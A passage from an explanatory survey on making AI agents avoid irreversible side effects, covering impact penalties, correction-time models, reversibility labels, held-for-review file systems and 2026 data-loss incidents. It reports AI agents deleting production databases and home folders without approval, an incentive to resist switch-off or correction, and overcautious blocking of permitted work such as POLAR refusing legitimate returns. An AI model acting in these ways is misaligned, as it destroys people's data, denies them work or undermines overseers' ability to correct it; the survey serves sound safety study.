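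### Looking one step ahead or many

AUP compares each action with doing nothing for one step, which can hide an effect that takes longer to appear. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that people will switch off unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for each step the agent is running, and γ is 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch next and collect 249 points.

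The one-step comparison therefore gives disabling the switch a penalty of only 1. The penalty would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being switched off, which is worth 0. The one-step penalty is too small because AUP values a step of doing nothing as if the agent would then pursue the auxiliary reward as well as it could, which here means disabling the switch.

In the tests, an agent that looked one step ahead left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. With λ that high, it could never reach the goal in the other worlds, so no single λ worked in every world.

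Rollouts, which are simulations of what happens next, solved this problem. The agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, simulates doing nothing throughout, and compares the two results. With rollouts that ran to the ninth step, AUP passed the off-switch test. The exact length didn't matter as long as the rollout included the relevant events.

That condition is easy to meet in a world where episodes last at most 20 steps. But suppose that on the server, last night's backup includes the folder and expires after 30 days. Deleting the files has almost no impact in a 29-day rollout, because the agent could still restore them, but in a 31-day rollout they can't be recovered. The designer has to know roughly when effects will appear in order to look far enough ahead.

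The discount factor γ also affects the look-ahead, because it determines how much the auxiliary rewards depend on the near future. At the low end of the γ sweep, AUP penalised the agent heavily just for moving, since each step changed what it could reach soon. The agent performed best in the crate world when γ was about 0.996. When γ was closer to 1, the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

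Rollouts can also exaggerate an effect. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent considering a jump can't plan its landing, because the simulation assumes that it does nothing after taking off. Similarly, a server agent that has to stop a database before moving its files would predict that the database would stay off. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual plan instead. The measured impact would then be low only if the agent did restart the database.

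### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it afterwards. Their agent therefore receives a bonus for being able to complete a future task that it doesn't yet know:

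bonus = β·D·(average of γᴺ over all possible future tasks)

Each future task is to reach one particular state, and N is the number of steps needed to reach it from the current state. D is 1 once the current task is over and 1 − γ before that, because in this method 1 − γ is the chance that the current task ends at each step. β sets how much future tasks matter relative to the current one, so it plays the same role as λ.

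On its own, this bonus would encourage interference, such as taking the sushi before the customer can eat it. The researchers therefore imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start. They replace N with the larger of the two agents' times, so a task that would have become impossible anyway no longer counts. They prove that, in a world without randomness, this removes the incentive to interfere. In a random world, the agent would need to know in advance which events will happen, such as whether a visitor will knock over the vase.

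They compared this method with a simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state. In the last two worlds below, the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. The numbers are average interferences per episode for the sushi world and average side effects for the others:

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
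|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no comparison with inaction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to compute |
| Future tasks, compared with inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to compute |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The simpler bonus failed whenever the task required an irreversible action. Collecting a coin already made the starting state unreachable, so trapping the boxes did not reduce the agent's bonus any further. The neural network made the largest world feasible, but the agent still trapped about one box in three.

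The researchers set β by trying eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and keeping the highest that still let the agent complete its task. When the network estimated the bonus, they counted 90% of the full task reward as completion. This follows the method of starting with a high weight and lowering it, again in worlds where mistakes had no consequences.

### Side effects that the agent could still prevent

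The same paper shows that rollouts don't catch every delayed effect. In its example, an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase, so the agent should close the door behind it.

Suppose an agent compares each action with doing nothing for that step, using rollouts to simulate what follows. It receives a penalty for opening the door, because the simulation predicts that the vase will break, but it has to open the door to leave. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent's next action is compared with an outcome in which the vase breaks. The agent therefore gains nothing by closing the door, and leaves it open. Similarly, an agent that had to pause a server's nightly backups while it moved some files would have no reason to restart them.

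Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The vase is intact in that baseline, so the agent closes the door. But this baseline can also lead an agent to undo its own task, as when the agent that rescued a vase from the conveyor belt put it back. They suggest preventing this by rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done.

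Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this solution:

- A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects.
- Some tasks have no clear point of completion.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

An alternative proposal is to use a causal model of the task. The agent could then undo effects of the steps it took along the way, such as an open door, and leave in place the effects of completing the task, such as an intact vase.

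### When small actions have large effects

A longer look-ahead catches more delayed damage, but it also picks up small changes that grow over time, like the effects of lifting a finger in Naiff and Goel's example. Lindner and colleagues point out that in an environment very sensitive to ordinary actions such as moving, the agent does nothing unless the penalty weight λ is very low, and a very low λ may not prevent real damage.

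Lindner and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for agents that can predict the consequences of their actions in detail. Making an agent worse at prediction is not a good solution, because the agent needs predictions to avoid harm. Describing the world less precisely, for example by the number of readable files instead of every byte, helps only if small changes don't eventually affect that description.

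Like Armstrong and Levinstein, Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of two exact histories. As of 2021, they knew of no working impact measure based on this idea.

### When people correct the goal at a random time

AUP and the future-task method both assume that people may later want something else from the agent. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, ask how much weight the agent should give to that possibility. They model it as a delayed-specification game, in which the agent knows the probabilities of various possible goals but not which one is true. At a random correction time t, a person tells the agent the true goal. Before then the agent learns nothing about the goal, and its actions don't affect when the person speaks. A driver without a passenger is in a similar position and should wait somewhere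 convenient for many possible trips.

After time t, the agent should pursue the true goal as well as it can. Before then, the best policy is the one that maximises

E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁)] + E[γᵗ·V̄(sₜ)]

Here sᵢ is the state after i steps, and R̄(s) is the reward in state s averaged over the possible goals. V̄(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onward by pursuing one goal, averaged over the goals. E is the average over correction times and the states the policy leads to.

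The first part is the reward the agent expects before the correction. It depends only on R̄ because the agent can't yet tell the goals apart. The second part is the agent's ability to pursue whichever goal turns out to be true.

The paper states the theorem in terms of a quantity called POWER, which rescales V̄ and leaves out the reward for the current step:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ)·(V̄(s) − R̄(s))

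Multiplying the earlier expression by 1 − γ and substituting gives the published form:

(1 − γ)·E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹·POWER(sₜ)]

The result is simpler if the chance of correction is the same at every step. If that chance is p, the agent can treat the problem as an ordinary one with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ and this reward:

R̄(s) − (p/(1 − p))·(V̄(s′) − V̄(s))

where s′ is the state that doing nothing would have led to by then. This looks like an impact penalty with p/(1 − p) in place of λ. The weight is 1 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001. An agent that expects never to be corrected gives no weight to keeping its options open.

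Unlike AUP, this formula rewards the agent for gaining abilities. Turner and colleagues warn that such an agent may stop people from correcting it in order to keep those abilities. The model rules this out by assuming that the agent's actions can't affect the correction time.

### How the expected correction time changes the decision

Suppose an irreversible action gains 1 point now and reduces what the agent can achieve after the correction by 5 points, averaged over the possible goals. The agent has to discount that loss by the expected value of γᵗ, which is

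pγ/(1 − (1 − p)γ)

With γ at 0.99, the decision depends on p as follows:

| Chance of correction per step | Average wait | Expected discount | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.98 | 4.9 | Refuse |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.50 | 2.5 | Refuse |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.09 | 0.45 | Act |

The agent switches from refusing to acting when the average wait exceeds about 400 steps. The choice depends on how this wait compares with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps here. When the two are equal, the agent counts about half of the later loss. If γ were 0.9999, the agent would count 91% of the loss even with an average wait of 1,000 steps, and it would refuse.

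On the server, the same agent with the same beliefs about the folder would keep it if the administrator usually replied within 100 steps, but delete it if a reply usually took 1,000. This is odd, because the laboratory needs its measurements just as much in both cases. It happens because the discount factor gives less weight to a loss that people discover later.

The theorem also needs an estimate of the harm. The 5 points are an average loss, for example a 10% chance that the true goal involves the files, multiplied by a loss of 50 points. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities of the possible goals are hard to specify. They hope that existing impact measures work reasonably well whatever those probabilities are, but have not proved it.

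People also correct agents built on language models in the middle of a task, for example when an administrator adds that nothing from the laboratory may be deleted. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts the actions an agent has already taken by how easily they can be undone. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, and moving one is easy to reverse. Some actions have no exact inverse, so the agent can only compensate for them, and others have a permanent effect. Once the agent has taken an action of these last two kinds, a better model or prompt can't make it easier to undo. Changing the tools can make such actions easier to undo, for instance if the delete command moves files to a recoverable folder.

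### Choosing a distribution from an average

If the designer knows only the average correction time, Turner and colleagues recommend a geometric distribution, which gives the same chance p of correction at every step. For an average of 100 steps, p is 0.01. Among distributions over whole numbers of steps with that average, the geometric one has the highest entropy, which roughly means it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the average. It also makes the problem easier to solve, because the best policy doesn't change over time.

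The average alone still leaves a lot open. Suppose the later loss is 2.5 points instead of 5, and the gain is still 1:

| Correction time, with an average of 100 steps | Expected discount | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always step 100 | 0.37 | 0.9 | Act |
| Geometric | 0.50 | 1.2 | Refuse |
| Step 1 (90%) or step 991 (10%) | 0.89 | 2.2 | Refuse |

The geometric distribution is a reasonable default, but the agent has no evidence for preferring it to the others. Administrators also return at regular times, such as after lunch or on Monday morning, so the chance of hearing from them varies with the time and day.

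A fixed p also prevents the agent from learning from silence. Suppose the agent instead starts out thinking it equally likely that the administrator has a 10% chance of replying at each step or will never reply. With a later loss of 5 points, the agent at first refuses to delete the folder because the expected loss is about 2.3. After 50 steps with no reply, it puts the chance of ever being corrected at about 0.5%. The expected loss is then only 0.02, so the agent treats the silence as permission and deletes the folder, although nobody has told it anything about the files.

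An agent with no idea of the timescale can't use the recommendation, because it doesn't know the average. It has to guess whether p is closer to 0.01 or 0.001, and the first table shows that what it does can depend on this guess.

### Testing the theory in two small worlds

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with an unpenalised agent in two of the earlier test worlds, one with the crate and one with the person. They assumed that each agent would be corrected at step 10. Each agent's score was the reward it would have earned up to then under some hidden goal, plus the most it could earn afterward by pursuing that goal.

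The researchers first drew 1,000 random goals, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. In the crate world, AUP scored higher for 78% of the goals, with an average advantage of 15.6 points. In the world with the person, it scored higher for only 49%, with an average advantage of 1.2 points. AUP did slightly worse about half the time there, but its wins were larger than its losses. The researchers could not explain the difference between the two worlds.

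They then used the designers' intended goal, which penalises the side effect. AUP's advantage was 472 points in the crate world and 495 in the other. This is unsurprising, because Turner and his co-authors designed AUP to pass these tests. The opposite goal, which rewards the side effect, is more informative. AUP fell only 2 points behind in the crate world and 20 in the other, since it could still push the crate or bump into the person after the correction.

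These results suggest that the score is a sensible measure of whether an agent has kept its options open. They don't show how to choose λ when the correction time is unknown, because the researchers tested only one correction time and one value of λ, 0.01. That value was far below the 0.67 used in the earlier AUP experiments, but the researchers had also stopped dividing the penalty by its scale and had multiplied the task reward by 0.004. They have not proved that AUP is ever the best policy in a delayed-specification game.

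The theorem and both methods also protect what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* makes this point about AUP and future tasks. Suppose the server agent moves the laboratory's measurements to an encrypted drive that only the agent can open. The agent can still pursue every goal that involves the measurements, so its measured impact is close to zero. But the scientists can't read their data until someone tells the agent to give it back.

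## Making agents reluctant to take irreversible actions

Impact measures discourage all large changes. An agent could instead hold back only from changes that nobody can undo. In the 1970s, economists studying decisions such as whether to build on wilderness worked out when this kind of reluctance is worthwhile.

Suppose deleting the folder is equally likely to gain 50 points or lose 30. Deleting it now is worth 10 points on average. If the agent waits one period and then learns which case it is in, it can delete the folder in the good case and keep it in the bad one. Because the gain comes one period later, it is multiplied by a discount factor δ, so waiting is worth half of 50δ, or 25δ. This is better than deleting now if δ is above 0.4. If δ is 0.9, for example, waiting is worth 22.5 points.

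If the agent will learn nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble afterwards, so waiting is worth only 10δ and deleting now is better. Reluctance helps only when the agent will learn something by waiting and the delay loses little value.

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by the economist Claude Henry the same year showed more generally that the chance to learn can justify postponing an irreversible investment, even when waiting has drawbacks. Economists call the gain quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the best immediate commitment. With δ at 0.9, the server agent's best commitment is to delete now for 10 points, so its quasi-option value is 12.5.

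*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the rule that companies should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the information from waiting is worth. In the server example, waiting without getting any information would reduce the gamble's value from 10 to 9, so deferring loses 1 point. The information adds 13.5 points, so by this rule the agent should wait.

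### How much the agent has to know

Information doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to be good enough to change the decision. Suppose the agent learns only the result of a check, which is equally reliable in both cases:

| Accuracy of the check | Value of waiting when δ is 0.9 | Waiting pays if δ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22.5 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 18.9 | 0.48 |
| 75% | 13.5 | 0.67 |
| 62.5% or less | 9 | Never |

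With an accuracy below 62.5%, the agent would delete the folder even after a bad result, so the check is useless.

More generally, let G be the gain from deleting a folder that nobody needs, H the loss from deleting one that someone needs, and p the chance that someone needs it. If waiting reveals the truth, it is better than deleting now when

p·H > (1 − δ)·(1 − p)·G

The left side is the expected harm of deleting now, and the right side is the expected gain that would be lost by waiting. If the agent knows that waiting would lose little of the gain, it needs to know very little about the harm. For example, if δ is 0.99 and G is 50, the right side is at most half a point, so the agent should wait if the expected harm exceeds that. An agent that doesn't know when the disk will fill up doesn't know δ, so it can't use this shortcut.

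The agent also has to know that information will arrive. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's argument concerns information that comes with time, whatever the decision maker does. The administrator's return from leave would provide this kind of information. The agent can learn other facts only by acting. For example, it could rename the folder for a day and see whether any program stops working. This is usually a good test because the agent can change the name back, but the synchronisation program described earlier would respond by deleting every other copy.

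Estimates of the value of waiting vary widely. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary values of the forest right. By contrast, in a small survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the price respondents put on losing the chance to learn was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The Costa Rican result suggests that an agent that badly misjudges what files are worth gains little from carefully calculating when to wait.

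### More information and less caution

The prospect of better information doesn't always make people more cautious. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that when the choice is all or nothing, as with deleting a whole folder, this prospect can discourage an irreversible act but never encourage it, because information is useful only to someone who still has a choice. He proved the same for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over.

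The result can reverse for other choices of degree. In one of Epstein's models, a person decides how much to spend now and how much to save, and later learns something about the return on savings. Spending is irreversible. Better information gives the person a reason to save more, because they will be able to use the money well. But it also makes them better off in the future, which is a reason to spend more today. In this model, people with a relative risk aversion (a measure of dislike for risk) below 1 save more, and people above 1 save less.

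An agent managing a server could face a similar choice about its last 100 gigabytes of free space. If it expects to learn tomorrow how to store data more compactly, it may use more of the space today.

Later economists have disputed how often this happens. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the preference for keeping options open holds in most models where the choice is a matter of degree, and that the two real exceptions they examine are probably unimportant in practice. Part of the dispute is about definitions, since they count a choice as more cautious if it is closer to the one that leaves the most flexibility, which isn't always the smallest investment. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds widely, but not when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. None of this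 weakens the original argument when the action is deleting a folder.

### When doing nothing is irreversible

A more serious problem is that waiting can also cause permanent loss. A person who sees smoke in a server room can set off the sprinklers, which will ruin some machines, or wait for confirmation while the fire spreads. The OECD chapter makes the same point about climate change. Governments may be unable to recover the money they spend on cutting emissions, but warming may do irreversible damage while they wait for better science.

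Suppose the disk has a chance r of filling up while the server agent waits, which would destroy customer orders worth 100 points, and that deleting the folder now would prevent this. When δ is 0.9, waiting is then worth 22.5 − 100r, which beats deleting now only if r is below 12.5%. An agent that doesn't know the timescale can't tell whether r is below 12.5%.

Waiting can itself be irreversible when a backup is about to expire. If a faulty program has damaged the folder and the last clean copy expires at midnight, an agent that waits until morning for permission to restore the folder will be too late. Waiting can also make a later action irreversible. The agent would have an hour to undo a deletion made at 11 p.m., but if it waits until 1 a.m. to delete the same files, it can't recover them.

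Not knowing which of several probability models is right can even shorten the optimal wait for an agent that plans for the worst case, as the optimal-stopping models discussed earlier show.

A flat rule against irreversible actions would stop an agent from sending an email, making a payment or permanently deleting anything, which rules out much of what people want agents for. It would forbid deleting a blurred photograph as strictly as deleting the only copy of a laboratory's measurements. It would also permit harmful actions that are reversible, such as switching off a hospital's patient records system for an hour. Switching the system back on would not undo any wrong treatment a doctor gave in the meantime.

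Such a rule makes more sense as a default for a narrow set of actions, where an agent knows that waiting would do little harm. Even then, the agent has to recognise that an action is irreversible before taking it.

### Learning what can be reversed

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of reversibility to automated planning, where an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the original state. It cites three early attempts to learn reversibility from experience instead of deriving it from a description of the world, and two of these show the main ideas.

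In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to do the task and another to return to the starting state. They also used an estimate of how well the return policy could get back from each situation. The agent could check this estimate before taking a step, and it blocked the step if the estimate was too low. A robot learning to walk along a ledge could thus turn back before falling off.

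In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to estimate which of two observations came first, a method that doesn't require anyone to label changes as reversible or irreversible. If an intact vase always comes before a broken one in the agent's records, breaking the vase is probably irreversible. An open door comes before a closed door about as often as after it, so closing a door is probably reversible.

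These methods don't require an estimate of H, but a designer still has to decide how confident the agent must be that it can go back. The return policy also needs a time limit, since a folder that takes three weeks to reconstruct can be recovered in a year-long run but not in a one-day run.

Both methods learn from many attempts, so they suit a simulator better than a live server. The order in which events usually happen can also mislead an agent about whether they can be undone. In most companies' records, a program's version number only goes up, although an administrator could reinstall the old version in minutes. A folder that people have always restored after deletion would look safe to delete even if the backups had stopped working. Returning to the starting state is also sometimes the wrong aim, as with the agent that kept sushi from a customer. Relative reachability avoids some of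 these problems by considering many states, but it needs a model of which states the agent can reach.

### Labelling tools by whether people can undo them

Agents built on language models act through tools, such as a command that deletes a file or sends a message. People can label these tools in advance, so the agent doesn't need to learn by breaking things. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

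| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell someone |
| R2 | A further action makes up for the change at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without authorisation |

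An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if a full record of that state exists, the agent's existing access is enough to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting the server folder could therefore be R1 if the agent can restore it from a backup, R3 if only an administrator can, and R4 if it is the only copy. A tool with no label counts as R4.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call other programs. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115 in R4. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were stricter. The disagreements were often about who might see a change or who could reverse it, and two careful people could disagree on those points too.

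The researchers also tested whether some recommended ways of undoing actions work, with these results:

- Restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit, but it also erased anything a colleague had written since. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work if it was in a separate paragraph. If both had changed the same line, the merging program left the file alone.
- Deleting a newly created database table returned the database to its earlier state, along with the loss of a row that someone had added in the meantime.
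- After closing a browser tab, reopening it recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered text from a more elaborate editor.

A label attached to "close tab" can't capture these differences. The database example also shows that an agent can restore the previous state exactly and still destroy something. On a busy server, the time since the action matters because other people have had longer to build on the change.

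Labels fail most clearly for information that has left the server. An agent can delete a message it posted, but people may already have read it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat deliberate disclosure to outsiders as R4 whether or not the agent can delete the message. Incidental disclosure is harder to classify. Moving a folder is easy to reverse, but if the move triggers an automatic email to a customer, the agent can't undo that. Their rules currently classify such a move only by the change to the folder.

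To see how often the labels would interrupt an agent, the researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs and counted the points where their system would have asked for approval. In 29 of these runs, they could identify the action that achieved an attacker's harmful goal. Their system would have paused before all 29 actions, while a simple rule of asking before any change would have paused before 18. The system would have caught the other 11 by treating a web visit as a possible leak once the agent had read private data, since a web address can carry data out.

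In 1,209 harmless runs, the labels would have produced 1,904 requests for approval, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. The labels caught more leaks but would not have saved people any work. Nobody knows how the agents or their users would have responded to the pauses, because the actions had already happened.

A label's class describes whether someone can repair a loss, not how bad the loss would be. The label can also include how long an undo will work, but this entry is optional. An agent relying on an R1 label without it could delete the folder a minute after its backup expired.

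### Scoring the way back

POLAR, the system built by Kang and colleagues, replaces classes with a score between 0 and 1. An expert first writes down what, if anything, can undo each tool's effect, and assigns each answer a weight. The scores work as follows:

- If there is an exact way back, the score is the expert's confidence in it, w.
- If the way back works only under some condition, the score is w when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
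- If another action can make up for part of the effect, the score is w·(1 − loss), where the loss might represent a cancellation fee.
- If the effect is irreversible or reaches the outside world, the score is 0.

Before the agent makes a change, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would reverse it. The sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. For example, undoing a folder move might require moving the folder back, which scores 1, and restarting a database that the move interrupted, which scores 0.81 because it has a w of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1. The whole sequence then scores 0.81, so the agent may move the folder. A sequence with ten such restarts would also score 0.81, even though their losses would add up.

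Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service, with six models in each of three businesses. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations. The best results were for an airline, where four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The two strongest models did worse.

In the retail tests, five of the six models did worse, with GPT-OSS-120B's score falling from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR most often blocked that model from processing returns and exchanges because these had effects outside the system, even though customers can have good reasons for wanting them. On a server, an expert who also labelled email as having outside effects would stop the agent from emailing the folder's owner to ask whether anyone needed the folder.

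The airline results don't show that the scores themselves helped, either. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues removed every kind of entry except exact inverses. The airline had none of those, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The model gained 0.087 points under this near-total ban, slightly more than the 0.080 it gained with the full system. The task score also doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

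POLAR's weights partly reflect harm, since the expert has to say how much a cancellation loses. But an irreversible action scores 0 whether it destroys a photograph or a year's measurements. POLAR accounts for time only if the expert includes it in a condition, such as a booking being less than a day old. The threshold is also a choice about how cautious to be. In one set of recorded airline decisions, at least one proposed action passed in 37% of cases at a threshold of 0.80 and 18% at 0.85.

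### Making up for what the agent can't reverse

Since 1987, engineers have used a database pattern called a saga, which divides a long job into steps and gives each one a compensating action, a partial remedy such as a refund. If the job fails, the program runs these actions in reverse order. Kang and colleagues describe two adaptations for language-model agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the job. STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, gives a separate agent a record of every step so that it can undo the steps if a repair makes things worse.

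Compensating for an action never fully undoes it. A company can follow a mistaken email with a correction, but some people will read only the first message, and the company may be unable to find everyone who acted on it.

*Revisable by Design* therefore argues that an agent's tools limit how flexible it can be. If an administrator changes an instruction halfway through a task, the agent's earlier actions may make the new instruction difficult or impossible to satisfy in full.

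The paper proposes that the agent find the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and cannot be exactly undone. The agent then goes back to just before that action, repairs what it can and makes a new plan. In tests with simulated tools, this produced results about as good as starting again, which threw away 14.6 times as many completed steps.

The bound is sound for actions the agent has already taken, but a better model can avoid such actions. An agent that needs to copy a folder, check the copy and email a customer can send the email last. The paper also measures a task's difficulty by the share of available tools that are harmless or exactly reversible, and infers from that share how many harmful actions an agent will take. This doesn't follow, because an agent may have ten irreversible tools and never use them.

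The paper leaves elapsed time out of its description of the agent's state because nobody can recover it. But going back and redoing work takes more time. If the disk is about to fill up, a designer would have to count that time as a drawback of each repair.

### Holding changes until a person accepts them

Designers can also change the tools so that fewer mistakes become permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces YoloFS, a file system that does this. In "YOLO mode", an agent runs without asking for approval. Many users choose it because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of questions.

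The usual safeguards inspect the text of a command, which may not reveal its effects. A filter that blocks the standard delete command won't stop a short Python program that deletes the same file. A command that builds a program may also run a hidden script that empties a folder. YoloFS watches the files themselves:

1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original in place. The agent sees the files as if the change had happened.
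2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed.
3. If the agent notices a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot.
4. When the agent finishes, a person reviews the remaining changes and accepts or rejects them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, without being told to look for it.

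In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and thought they were normal. One script copied a program to a new location and then deleted the source code. The agent took the deletion to be part of the process. YoloFS still held these changes for review, so the original files were safe until someone accepted the changes. The researchers did not test whether people would notice the damage, and a tired reviewer might miss it as the agent did.

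On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS cut the average number of interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 with its own safeguards, so other approaches can keep interruptions low too.

This approach doesn't require an estimate of the harm from changing a file, because the person decides after seeing the result. It does not work for reading secrets. Once an agent has read a password, it may send it elsewhere, and restoring the file will not make the password secret again. YoloFS therefore asks for permission before the agent opens sensitive files, so someone has to judge which files are sensitive. If nobody answers in time, it denies access. That is a sensible default for a password, but it could prolong an outage if the agent needs the file to fix it.

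YoloFS also covers only files, so it can't hold back a payment or a change to a database on another machine. Designers could apply the same idea to some actions that don't involve files, for example by giving the agent an outbox that holds each email for ten minutes. They would then have to decide how long a message can wait.

For the server agent, the delay is harder to avoid. YoloFS keeps the original of every deleted file until a person accepts the deletion, so deleting the 400-gigabyte folder frees no space until then. This protects the laboratory's measurements, but if the disk fills up at three in the morning while the administrator is asleep, the orders will still stop.

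## How current AI agents handle irreversible actions

In 2026, a typical agent's caution comes from its training, its written instructions and the limits its operator has set. The agent does not calculate an impact penalty or the value of waiting. Two cases of lost data show what such agents overlook.

### PocketOS and the live database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental businesses use for bookings and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent erased the database and the backups stored with it through a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Tom's Hardware reported that this took nine seconds.

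The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, without asking anyone. A summary on bubbles.town adds that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete live data. Railway did not ask for confirmation before deleting the volume, and it kept the volume's backups inside the volume.

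The agent apparently guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. It could probably have learned otherwise by looking up the volume and reading Railway's documentation, or it could have asked. Suppose a reply would have taken an hour and the chance of deleting live data was only 1%. By the rule for when to ask, H/c > D/p, the agent should have asked if losing the database would be worse than delaying a routine test by 6,000 minutes, or about four days. The deletion caused a 30-hour crisis for the company and its customers, so even rough estimates of the two quantities would have been enough.

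Crane's post presents a written confession from the agent. The confession is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked about a past action writes a new explanation, which may not match the action's actual cause.

The loss also turned out to be reversible. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway, PocketOS's provider, recovered the data within days, apparently in full, and then widened its policy of waiting 48 hours before making a deletion permanent. PocketOS could not undo the deletion itself, and the agent had no reason to count on Railway being able to.

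### Deleted home directories

In July 2026, developers complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their data. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three separate reports. One developer said the damage began after the agent had finished its task.

OpenAI investigated a handful of reports of an agent deleting files, and Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained the usual cause (quoted in Willison, 2026). On many computers, a variable called $HOME holds the location of the user's personal files. The agent tried to point $HOME to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox (a restricted area that limits what the agent can change) and no automatic review of its commands.

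The PocketOS agent could have noticed that it was guessing. But an agent that wrongly believes $HOME points to a temporary folder has no reason for doubt, so an instruction to check when in doubt would not help. Printing the folder's location takes less than a second, a delay that would almost never matter, so a designer could require the agent to do this before deleting any folder, whatever it believes.

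The Decoder reported that OpenAI called these deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen even in full-access mode. OpenAI added safeguards and steered users toward safer settings.

### What OpenAI found in its own tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026), a safety report, describes similar behaviour. OpenAI had Sol continue its staff's recorded coding sessions from partway through, while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring program graded Sol's actions. Compared with the previous model, GPT-5.5, Sol more often did things that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI describes the rates as low.

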